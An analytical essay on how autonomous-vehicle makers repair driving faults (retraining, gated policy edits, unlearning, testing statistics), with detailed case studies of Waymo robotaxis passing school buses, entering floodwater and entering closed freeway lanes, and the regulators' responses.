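Retraining is meant to remove the tendency from the network itself. Waymo describes a loop in which a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company then generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the driving model on it. The retrained model drives in simulation while the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. Waymo releases the new version only after a separate safety review.

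The corrected examples have to begin in the moments before a failure, as they do in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), because by the last frame a crash may be unavoidable. At a stop sign, a useful example would start while the car still had room to brake gently. *RefineDrive* (2026) also shows the network its own failed path in training, along with the simulator's diagnosis and a safe alternative. On the road, the network receives only the scene and has to produce a good path on the first attempt.

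*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental parallel to the stop-sign problem. It simulates 29 kinds of situation in which a car must obey a traffic sign. Existing planners both obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. The researchers then wrapped eight planners in explicit sign rules, ran them all on the training scenes, and used the best successful drives to train a planner called PlanT-2.

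After retraining, PlanT-2's success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3% without a rule layer, compared with 67.3% for the original planner with one. Collisions fell from 43.3% of drives to 12.0% after retraining, and to 28.5% with the rule layer. A company could therefore release a rule first and later train the network on drives made under that rule, but it would still have to check whether the rule was safe to remove.

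The retrained planner still depended on detecting signs. When Smirnova and colleagues hid each sign's meaning but left the sign in the scene as an unlabelled object, compliance dropped from 90.3% to 28.9%. In the main tests, the simulator supplied each sign's meaning directly, so the high scores don't account for the errors a camera would make. The planner also became slower and its efficiency score fell by half, although some of its earlier speed must have come from ignoring limits. Every test scene contained a target sign, so the experiment cannot show whether driving got worse in scenes without one.

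Retraining often makes driving worse in some scenes. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) compared results on 658 difficult scenes before and after retraining and counted 93 repairs and 20 new failures, even though the method included steps to preserve existing skills.

Smirnova and colleagues needed only one graphics processor for their fairly small network, so the training run need not take long. Collecting examples and testing the result take longer. Any change to shared weights can affect how the car behaves in any situation, so the company has to retest much more than stop signs. For a large commercial system, weeks seems a more realistic estimate than days.

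### Editing and unlearning

Ideally, engineers would change the network's behaviour in the dangerous situations and nowhere else. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, came close to this in simulation. They froze the original policy and added a small network that can correct its output:

new action = original action + gate × correction

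The gate is either 0 or 1, and two further networks set it. They estimate whether the original policy will stay safe from the car's present position and, if not, whether a correction could return the car to a position where the policy would stay safe. The gate opens only when they estimate that the policy will become unsafe and that a correction could still work. Otherwise, the car drives exactly as it did before.

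Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 urban scenarios, including 244 in which the original policy had a collision or left the drivable area. They compared it with conventional reinforcement learning, which trains by reward and penalty and could change every weight.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Gated correction | 117 | 13 | 140 |
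| Full retraining | 111 | 593 | 726 |

Full retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but damaged far more, leaving the policy unsafe in about three times as many scenarios as at the start. However, the comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage because Guan and Li trained only on scenarios that the original policy had failed. A competent company would also train on plenty of ordinary driving. Their headline figure of a 48% reduction in incidents leaves out the 13 new failures. Including them lowers the reduction to 43%.

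The gated method repairs only what its designers count as unsafe, which here meant collisions and leaving the drivable area, not breaking traffic rules. In the case Guan and Li describe in detail, the car avoids a vehicle from the side by speeding up as it approaches a red light. To remove rolling stops, they would have to define a rolling stop as unsafe, and the gate would have to recognise stop signs. The old behaviour also remains in the frozen network and returns whenever the gate wrongly stays shut.

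Changing what happens inside the network is harder to control. Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, made NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 model give more weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. Across 50 lane-change scenarios, the planned path moved by 2.0 centimetres when they altered the first eight layers of the network and by 67.6 centimetres when they altered all 36. But the path tended to shift towards the road user, which could endanger a cyclist.

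Researchers use "unlearning" for two goals. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models, reserves the term for making a network match one that never saw certain training data, and treats suppressing unwanted behaviour as a separate task. A road-safety regulator mainly needs the unsafe behaviour suppressed. Deleting every clip of a rolling stop from the training data might not achieve that, since the network could learn the same habit from clips of drivers at yield signs.

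Experiments with other robots suggest that achieving one goal does not guarantee the other. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) measured both a robot's behaviour and the statistical traces of the deleted data, and found that one could change without the other. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) targets behaviour directly, by finding internal patterns that accompany unreliable actions and training the network to suppress them while keeping others. The experiments involve robots that handle objects, which is a very different task from driving through a busy junction.

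*Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) points out that most work on unlearning in robots assumes a fixed set of training data. But Waymo's fleet keeps learning, and it now trains on its own driving, which far exceeds Waymo's records of human driving. If old drives contain the unwanted behaviour and the Critic doesn't flag it, a later round of training could bring it back.

Waymo, Tesla and NVIDIA don't mention unlearning in these accounts of their systems. A gated correction leaves most driving unchanged, so it might eventually be quick to release. For now, these methods are still research and a poor choice for an urgent hotfix.

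### Testing the repair

The easiest test is to replay thousands of recorded encounters with stop signs and check whether the planned path now includes a complete stop. Engineers should also replay scenes that the old version handled well, to catch regressions.

A replay cannot show how other traffic would react if the car behaved differently. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video, in which the surrounding traffic moves but does not respond to the car. If the recorded car rolled through a junction and the new version stops, the vehicle behind will drive through it in the replay. The rear-end collision in the stop-sign example would be hard to find this way.

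A closed-loop simulation can reveal such a collision because the other vehicles react. However, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) notes that simulators built from recorded drives look realistic but work poorly on scenes unlike the recordings, and proposes generating the scenes with a learned model instead. As a compromise, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes testing the software on the original images and then on artificial ones prepared in advance, which avoids running a fully interactive simulation.

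Smirnova and colleagues found that a general driving score had a weak negative correlation (−0.20) with success at obeying signs and reaching the destination. An overall score can therefore improve while the targeted behaviour remains, so engineers need to test for that behaviour specifically.

The new version can next run silently in real cars. It receives live sensor data and plans a path, but the old version still drives, so the new one can't endanger anyone. Engineers study the places where the two disagree. As with replay, the main weakness is that other road users don't respond to the new version's decisions. They first do so in a staged rollout. Even a company with all these tests can release an update that falls short, as Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses suggests.

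### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with a certain situation, and the encounters are independent. The chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if engineers observe no failures in *n* encounters, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

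In Tesla's European tests, supervised cars on fixed routes in six cities had to give way to trams 1,181 times, and the safety driver never had to intervene. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.25%, or one in 400. At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 trams a day would fail about 25 times a day.

Stop signs were among the cars' weakest areas in the same tests. The cars passed 2,516 of 2,707 encounters, a failure rate of 7.1%. But Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical, and it did not say how many were incomplete stops. To show that a repair had cut the rate to a tenth of that, engineers would need about 425 encounters in a row without a failure. To show a rate below one in 100,000, they would need 300,000 without a failure, or about 474,000 with one.

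These figures assume that encounters are independent, which is rarely true in road tests. Tesla drove its six routes 611 times, so the cars must have met many crossings repeatedly. If success depended mainly on the layout of each crossing, and the routes had only ten tram crossings between them, the test would count as about ten encounters and the bound would be 26%. Failures on real roads do cluster in this way. NHTSA found that several incidents in which Teslas ran red lights had occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, a problem that thousands of successful drives through other junctions would not have revealed. Tesla has since acted to address it.

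A clean record is weaker evidence about a new release because it comes from the old software. After full retraining, engineers cannot assume that any earlier result still holds. A rule layer or a gated correction preserves more of the evidence. In Guan and Li's experiment, the gate opened at some point in only 5.8% of the scenarios that were already safe, and in the rest the car drove exactly as before. Engineers could concentrate their new tests on the situations where the gate opens.

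The record can also lose value without any change to the software. A road crew may move a stop line or put up a temporary sign, or a company may start service in a city where trees hide more of the signs. Three thousand stops at permanent signs without a failure would put the failure rate at those signs below one in a thousand, but would provide little evidence about how the cars handle a portable sign beside a trench.

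## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping for school buses and then driving past them while children were still getting on or off. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that all 50 US states require traffic to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release and had corrected every affected car by 17 November without suspending its service. A year later, NHTSA was asking why the violations had continued.

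### How the fault arose

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. They also had to stay still for a school bus that was loading. These requirements seldom conflict, because a bus with its signals on isn't about to move, so a car waiting beside it isn't blocking it.

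The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo sent it to most of the fleet in mid-September. An encounter with a school bus could then go wrong in four steps:

1. The car detected the bus's signals and stopped, or began to.
2. The new prediction software estimated what the bus and other vehicles were about to do.
3. From that estimate, the system calculated that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
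4. The system ranked moving out of the way above waiting, and the car drove on.

The ranking in the fourth step was probably much older than the August release. It caused no harm as long as the system did not misclassify a waiting car as an obstruction.

The fault was therefore a regression, but engineers could not have found it by examining the new predictions or the priority feature alone. Waymo did not report that the new predictions were worse overall, and they may well have been better. The priority feature had not changed and may have worked correctly around city buses. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to test the whole system around loading school buses and keep watching after the car stopped, because the car would have passed a test that ended there.

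The hotfix changed the ranking so that a car no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo does not mention correcting the predictions, so a car may still calculate that it is in the way, but it should now wait regardless. This delays other traffic very little, since the law requires the vehicles around the car to wait as well.

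The new ranking is a more reliable fix than adjusting the predictions because it works even when a prediction is wrong. But like a stop-sign rule, it depends on the car recognising the signals.

### Eight weeks to the last car

The first event that Waymo later attributed to the fault occurred on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

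On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car coming out of a side street stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side. It passed close to students getting off on the right, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo later said the bus had been blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there. The car slowed in one account and stopped in the other, so it is unclear whether this was also Waymo's "first known event". The video led NHTSA to open an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October.

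That month, Waymo's engineers were studying why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. They found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, and after validating it, Waymo sent it out in stages from 5 to 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and Waymo filed it on 10 December. By then the cars needed no further repair, and Waymo had no other owners to notify because it owned them all.

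Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after the first known event, and the hotfix took another 18 days to reach the last car. Tesla had begun to withdraw its faulty October 2021 release within a day. Waymo could in principle have rolled back too, since this fault did not appear before the August release, but it gave no reason for not doing so. By late October the older software was more than two months out of date, and returning to it would have undone any repairs made since.

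In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argued that Waymo acted only under public pressure. The dates partly support this, because the hotfix decision came 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation and one day after lawyers for Austin's schools wrote to demand action. But the engineers had already developed the correction by then, so they must have started work before the letter arrived.

### The request for restricted hours

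The Austin Independent School District put cameras on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. By late October 2025 the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in unpaid fines and fix the problem immediately. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates".

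Two weeks later the total was 19, or about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo's lawyers, reports five violations since Waymo's reply. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working.

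The recall report suggests another explanation, that some or all of those five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo sent its letter on 5 November, the first day of the staged rollout, and the latest of the 19 violations occurred on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. If the cars did have the old software, Waymo reassured the district too early, and the five violations are weak evidence about the hotfix.

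Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The restriction would have covered just over eight hours a day. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply, in an email published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*.

Waymo refused. In *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, Wilkins quotes the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, as saying the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

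The district argued that it had video of a specific danger to children and knew the hours when it arose. Sneed said that anyone concerned about students' safety should stop doing what the recordings had shown to be unsafe. Waymo had not yet shown that it had a working fix, so the district wanted the cars off the road until it did.

Waymo compared its cars with human drivers. Its Field Safety Committee began studying the relative risk on 30 October. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Waymo also said that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path, could still detect pedestrians as they passed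 a bus, and had not hit anyone.

Waymo also cited its wider record, including 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the same cities. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) noted that two independent analyses supported the general claim that Waymo's cars are safer. If they are, a pause might have done harm by sending passengers to human drivers, who also pass school buses and injure more pedestrians. This is the best argument for refusing to pause, though Waymo does not make it explicitly in its quoted statements.

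Koopman replied that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human in each specific situation, and that a good average does not excuse a known failure in one of them. He wanted Waymo to treat loading school buses as outside its operating domain until it could handle them. Pausing for eight hours a day was one way to do this. Cars could also avoid scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, or wait for every stopped school bus whether or not its signals appeared to be on. Austin ISD had shared bus locations through a tracking app since 2016.

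These narrower restrictions seem to address both sides' concerns. They would have protected children at most stops, and Waymo would have lost far fewer trips than with a pause through both rush hours. Waymo accepted a comparable restriction in April 2026 when, according to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits because its cars could drive into floodwater.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

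By mid-January 2026, Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 citations that school year for passing its buses, including 24 to Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Koopman put Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars, which makes 12 violations for every 100 cars, compared with roughly one for every 100 cars with human drivers.

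That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car does. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. The agency estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars, and the later recall covered 3,067, so each car drove between about 650 and 1,000 miles a week. A typical American car drives perhaps 250. Per mile, the Waymo cars committed roughly three to five times as many violations as human drivers. The estimate is crude, and 19 of the 24 violations came before Waymo had finished installing the hotfix, but it does not support the claim that the cars behaved better than human drivers around school buses.

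About 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, said Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police. By contrast, he told The Texas Tribune (2026), "the Waymos were not learning".

The 98% figure is weak evidence that drivers learn from a first citation. If only about 1% of cars receive a citation in a semester, nearly all drivers would avoid a second one by chance, even if the first had taught them nothing. Using the figure to judge Waymo also means comparing individual drivers with a whole fleet, which meets far more school buses than any one person. Pickford's complaint is stronger when applied to the company, because Waymo could correct every car it owned after a single violation, whereas a ticket can change the behaviour of only one motorist.

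### Violations after the hotfix

Austin ISD had counted 20 violations by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin reported more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and the district recorded another on 14 January. Allowing for holidays, there were six in about six weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week there would have been about nine, and chance alone would produce six or fewer about one time in five. The Austin figures are therefore consistent with either a real improvement or no improvement.

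The hotfix could not have addressed the cause of the violation on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

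The system evidently could not classify the signals confidently enough to act alone. It had stopped correctly and would have obeyed the law if it had kept waiting. The wrong remote answer removed its reason to wait, so the new ranking could not keep the car stopped. Waymo would need a different repair, such as better recognition of the lights, a second opinion before a car moves off, or a rule that no remote answer can release a car beside an extended stop arm.

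Four other vehicles passed the same bus while the Waymo car stood still, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past the bus. That supports Waymo's point about human drivers, but it doesn't make the road any safer for a child crossing it.

Other evidence also points to more than one cause. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes video of a car that, on 19 December, slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Koopman noted that many of the earlier videos showed no visible stop or slowing, which does not fit Waymo's account of cars that yielded and then moved off. In December, Waymo recorded the light patterns on Austin's buses, so its engineers apparently suspected that the cars were having trouble recognising signals.

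Atlanta's schools recorded six violations between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that occurred before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it recalled, all between 25 September and 14 November, although the two districts had recorded 25 violations by then. Some of those 25 may not have led to citations, but the hotfix probably did not address the cause of every violation.

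The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026. The agency can recommend changes but cannot enforce them, as Lung and Carlson (2026) pointed out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the findings in early 2027.

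### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has remedied the defect. The agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed, though a query can lead it to demand a new or wider recall. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published conclusions by early December.

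In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026". Both statements could be true. The hotfix may have fixed its intended fault while other causes persisted through the winter, until later changes fixed them.

The cars may have improved even though most incidents came after the remedy, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 49 in the 13 school weeks before 17 November and 51 afterwards. If the 51 were spread over the roughly 36 school weeks that followed, the rate would have fallen from 3.8 a week to 1.4. If they had all occurred by the end of March, it would have fallen only to 3.2 over that period. NHTSA has kept both the total and the number that Waymo reported confidential, so outsiders cannot tell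 which case is closer to the truth.

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 cars, but NHTSA's query covers 2,895. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives the lower figure as the number Waymo had updated by November 2025, but Waymo reported at the time that it had updated all 3,067. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes the 2,895 as cars with the fifth-generation driving system. Waymo may have retired the other 172 in the meantime, but neither the company nor the agency seems to have explained the difference. Both figures count cars with the software, not cars that passed a bus.

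Waymo's clean record since March is based on citations, which miss many events. In Austin, the school district's police mail a citation to the car's owner only if a camera on the bus captures the car, the contractor's staff pass on the footage, and the police judge it a violation. Bus drivers there had reported nothing about Waymo, and the police found the violations only by reviewing video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Where school buses have no cameras, a car can pass a stopped one and leave no public record. Waymo's first known event did not result in a citation.

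Peña said in January that the fleet encountered school buses thousands of times a week. At 2,000 a week, there would have been about 40,000 encounters in the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November. If every failure led to a citation, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 13,000. If only one in ten failures led to a citation, the upper limit would be one in 1,300, and the cars could still be passing a stopped bus once or twice a week.

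## Waymo's robotaxis, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's streets during school bus hours while it worked on their behaviour. Five months later, within hours of one of its cars entering floodwater, it restricted where they could drive. It has since restricted freeway driving in the same way several times, with mixed results, because some restrictions require the company to predict where the danger will be.

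### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, and reports no injuries.

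The car's perception had worked at least well enough to detect a hazard. The defect was in its response, because on faster roads the cars might slow for such water without stopping. Engineers could write a rule that always stops the car for water, but a car can probably detect water's surface more easily than its depth, so the rule would also stop cars for harmless puddles. At 40 mph, a car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs about 80 metres to stop, and the driver behind may not expect it to stop at all.

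Waymo first restricted where and when the cars could drive. That same day, it adjusted their maps and its weather controls to exclude conditions in which they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. In a statement quoted by IBTimes UK, the company said that during intense rain it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. All 3,791 affected cars had the restriction by the end of the day, whereas the school bus hotfix had reached the last car eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo could act this quickly because it didn't need to write and test new driving software.

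The cars still had the unsafe behaviour, and NHTSA treated the restriction as an interim remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report describing one. Waymo was still developing its final remedy, which was to include more software safeguards.

Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets after the April limits, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets may have been slower roads that the limits did not cover, and others may have flooded unexpectedly. Pausing service in a whole city means Waymo does not have to predict which streets will flood, but passengers there also lose trips on dry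 roads.

### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes all six zones as "pre-planned", but the cars did not respond to the closures.

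Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, the day of the flood. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the restriction applied only in Phoenix. Cars elsewhere used the same driving system but could still use freeways.

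On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, or both.

This kind of priority fault resembles the one that made cars leave stopped school buses. Near a lane closure, traffic bunches up as drivers merge. A car that gives too much priority to keeping its distance from other vehicles might treat the empty lane beyond the cones as the safest place to go. That lane is empty because a crew has closed it, and there may be workers or a parked truck a few hundred metres ahead.

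Passenger Elliot Slade described such a ride to CBS News in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their car reached a merge where lanes were disappearing. He said the car sped up through the construction zone while police chased it, and eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each.

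Waymo suspended all freeway driving on 19 May, the day after the seven entries, this time without waiting to find out whether the problem was local. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered the 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation driving system, the ones that could use freeways without a driver.

### What the June remedy changed

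When Waymo filed its report with NHTSA on 17 June, it promised improvements in general terms. It gave more detail in an amended report on 2 July. The new software made four changes:

- It improved the recognition of freeway construction zones.
- It gave construction zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- It slowed the car when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.
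- It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in that situation.

Waymo also improved its operations for identifying planned construction zones, keeping cars out of them, and dealing with any that entered. It enabled remote assistance to do more in those cases.

The first two software changes were meant to keep cars out of closed lanes, and the other two would limit the harm when a car entered one anyway. A car may miss a closure at the entrance but recognise it a few seconds later, when there are cones on both sides and machinery ahead. If it then slows from 60 to 30 mph, it can brake to a stop in about a quarter of the distance it would need at 60.

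Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June. According to NHTSA's copy of the amended report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) puts it on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. All of these dates could be right if Waymo first sent cars onto freeways without public passengers and reopened the rides a month later, but none of the accounts explains the gap. The amended report is the best evidence for when the cars returned to freeways.

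On that date, the cars went back nine days after the first installations. Suppose test cars with the new software had passed 50 lane closures a day during those nine days, or 450 in all, without entering any. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still have been as high as one in 150, and a fleet that passed 200 closures a day could have entered one or more daily. Waymo may have had much better evidence from simulation and from tests before 16 June. But a company needs to test such a repair on many closures to show that it works, and most freeway driving doesn't include one.

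The fleet's exposure then grew. Engadget reports that Waymo expanded its service area around the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego in August, and CBS News reports that it added freeway rides in Austin in September.

### Back in closed lanes

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in at least eight more events in closed freeway lanes. Waymo filed the resulting recall, 26E086, on 19 November. The recall covers more than 4,400 cars and includes the sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth. The filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so the June software had not fully fixed the recognition problem.

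On 6 November, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Its stated purpose was to keep cars away from closures, so it was an operating restriction, although Wilkins calls it a software update. On 9 November, three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had coned off for construction. Waymo tightened its limits the next day, and on 11 November it suspended driverless freeway rides in every market.

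The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its own order on 11 November, under rules it had adopted in April. The order bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing on the state's freeways without a human driver. It has no end date, and Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before the DMV will lift it. The DMV noted that the latest incidents had come after an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May entries.

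Besides the construction zones, the DMV cited a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which California Highway Patrol cars held back all the traffic behind them so that debris could be cleared from the road. According to Freedom Bunker, video shows a Waymo car overtaking the waiting vehicles at speed and then trying to pass the patrol cars. Several officers had to block its path with their vehicles before it stayed back.

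Sources disagree about when three cars entered the closure on Route 101 near Burlingame that the DMV cited. According to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman dated the entries to 5 November and the traffic break to 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, placed both incidents in the previous week, which would fit entries on 9 November but not a traffic break on the 6th. The Burlingame cars may be the three in the recall filing, in which case some accounts give the wrong date. Or they may be among the earlier eight, and may have prompted the restriction of 6 November. Either way, that restriction failed, because three cars entered closed lanes after it, according to the filing.

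It is also hard to tell how much the June remedy helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and at least eight events in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November. That looks like an improvement, especially as the fleet had grown, but Waymo did not give freeway miles or closures for either period. Most of the spring entries also occurred on two days, so one more night with several entries in October could have erased the difference.

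### Whether the danger was imminent

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and pointed out that nobody had been hurt. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the 13 work-zone entries in spring, and The Straits Times reports none from the closed-lane events in the November recall.

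There were at least 24 events across spring and autumn without a collision, which is only partly reassuring. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision could still be as high as one in eight per event. The true figure is probably much lower, because many closed lanes are empty for long stretches, but 24 events are too few to show that. The events are also not independent, since several cars drove into the same conditions on the same day.

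Waymo's overall safety record is little help in judging its freeway driving. Potter cites the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But Waymo has offered public freeway rides for only about a year, with a long interruption, so most of the driving behind that figure probably took place on ordinary streets. The DMV had evidence that one failure had returned after a repair. That seems sufficient reason to stop freeway driving, particularly as road workers had not agreed to the risk and would have little time to get out of the way.

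### Predicting closures and avoiding freeways

A restriction that keeps cars away from closed lanes but still lets them use freeways depends on knowing where the closed lanes will be. Road authorities publish many planned closures, but a crew may start early, close a different lane or finish late. There may be no notice of a closure after a crash or a burst pipe.

The expected number of entries is roughly

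entries = *N* × *m* × *f*

where *N* is the number of closures the cars would meet without a restriction, *m* is the share of them that the restriction misses, and *f* is the chance that a car enters a closure when it meets one. Suppose the fleet would meet 1,000 closures a week and enter 1% of them. With no restriction, there would be ten entries a week. If Waymo could predict 80% of the closures, there would still be two. To reduce entries to one a year, it could miss only about one closure in 500.

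Even this is probably too optimistic. The closures a company fails to predict tend to be new, brief or badly marked, which are also the ones a car is most likely to misread, so *f* would be higher for them than for the average closure.

Suspending all freeway driving reduces *N* to zero. Waymo only has to know which roads are freeways, and that doesn't change from one night to the next. The company can apply the limit when it plans a route, so nobody has to take over. Waymo's restrictions in 2026 relied on very different kinds of information:

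| Restriction | What Waymo had to know | How a car could still reach the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Flood limits, 20 April | Which fast roads may flood, and when | A road floods unexpectedly |
| Phoenix freeway limits, April | Which city has the problem | The same fault appears in another city |
| Closed-lane limits, 6 November | Where and when lanes will be closed | A crew closes a lane without enough notice |
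| Freeway suspension, 11 November | Which roads are freeways | A map or routing error sends a car up a ramp |

The suspension also covers dangers that nobody had thought to list. The traffic break on Interstate 280 had no cones or fixed location and probably lasted only minutes, so even a perfect list of construction zones would have left it out. A car that stays off freeways cannot encounter a traffic break there.

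Keeping the cars off freeways doesn't remove the risk entirely, because crews close lanes on city streets too, and a car that recognises cones poorly may drive into those closures. The consequences should usually be milder, since a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. Slower cars also have more time to detect the mistake, and on most city streets they can pull over.

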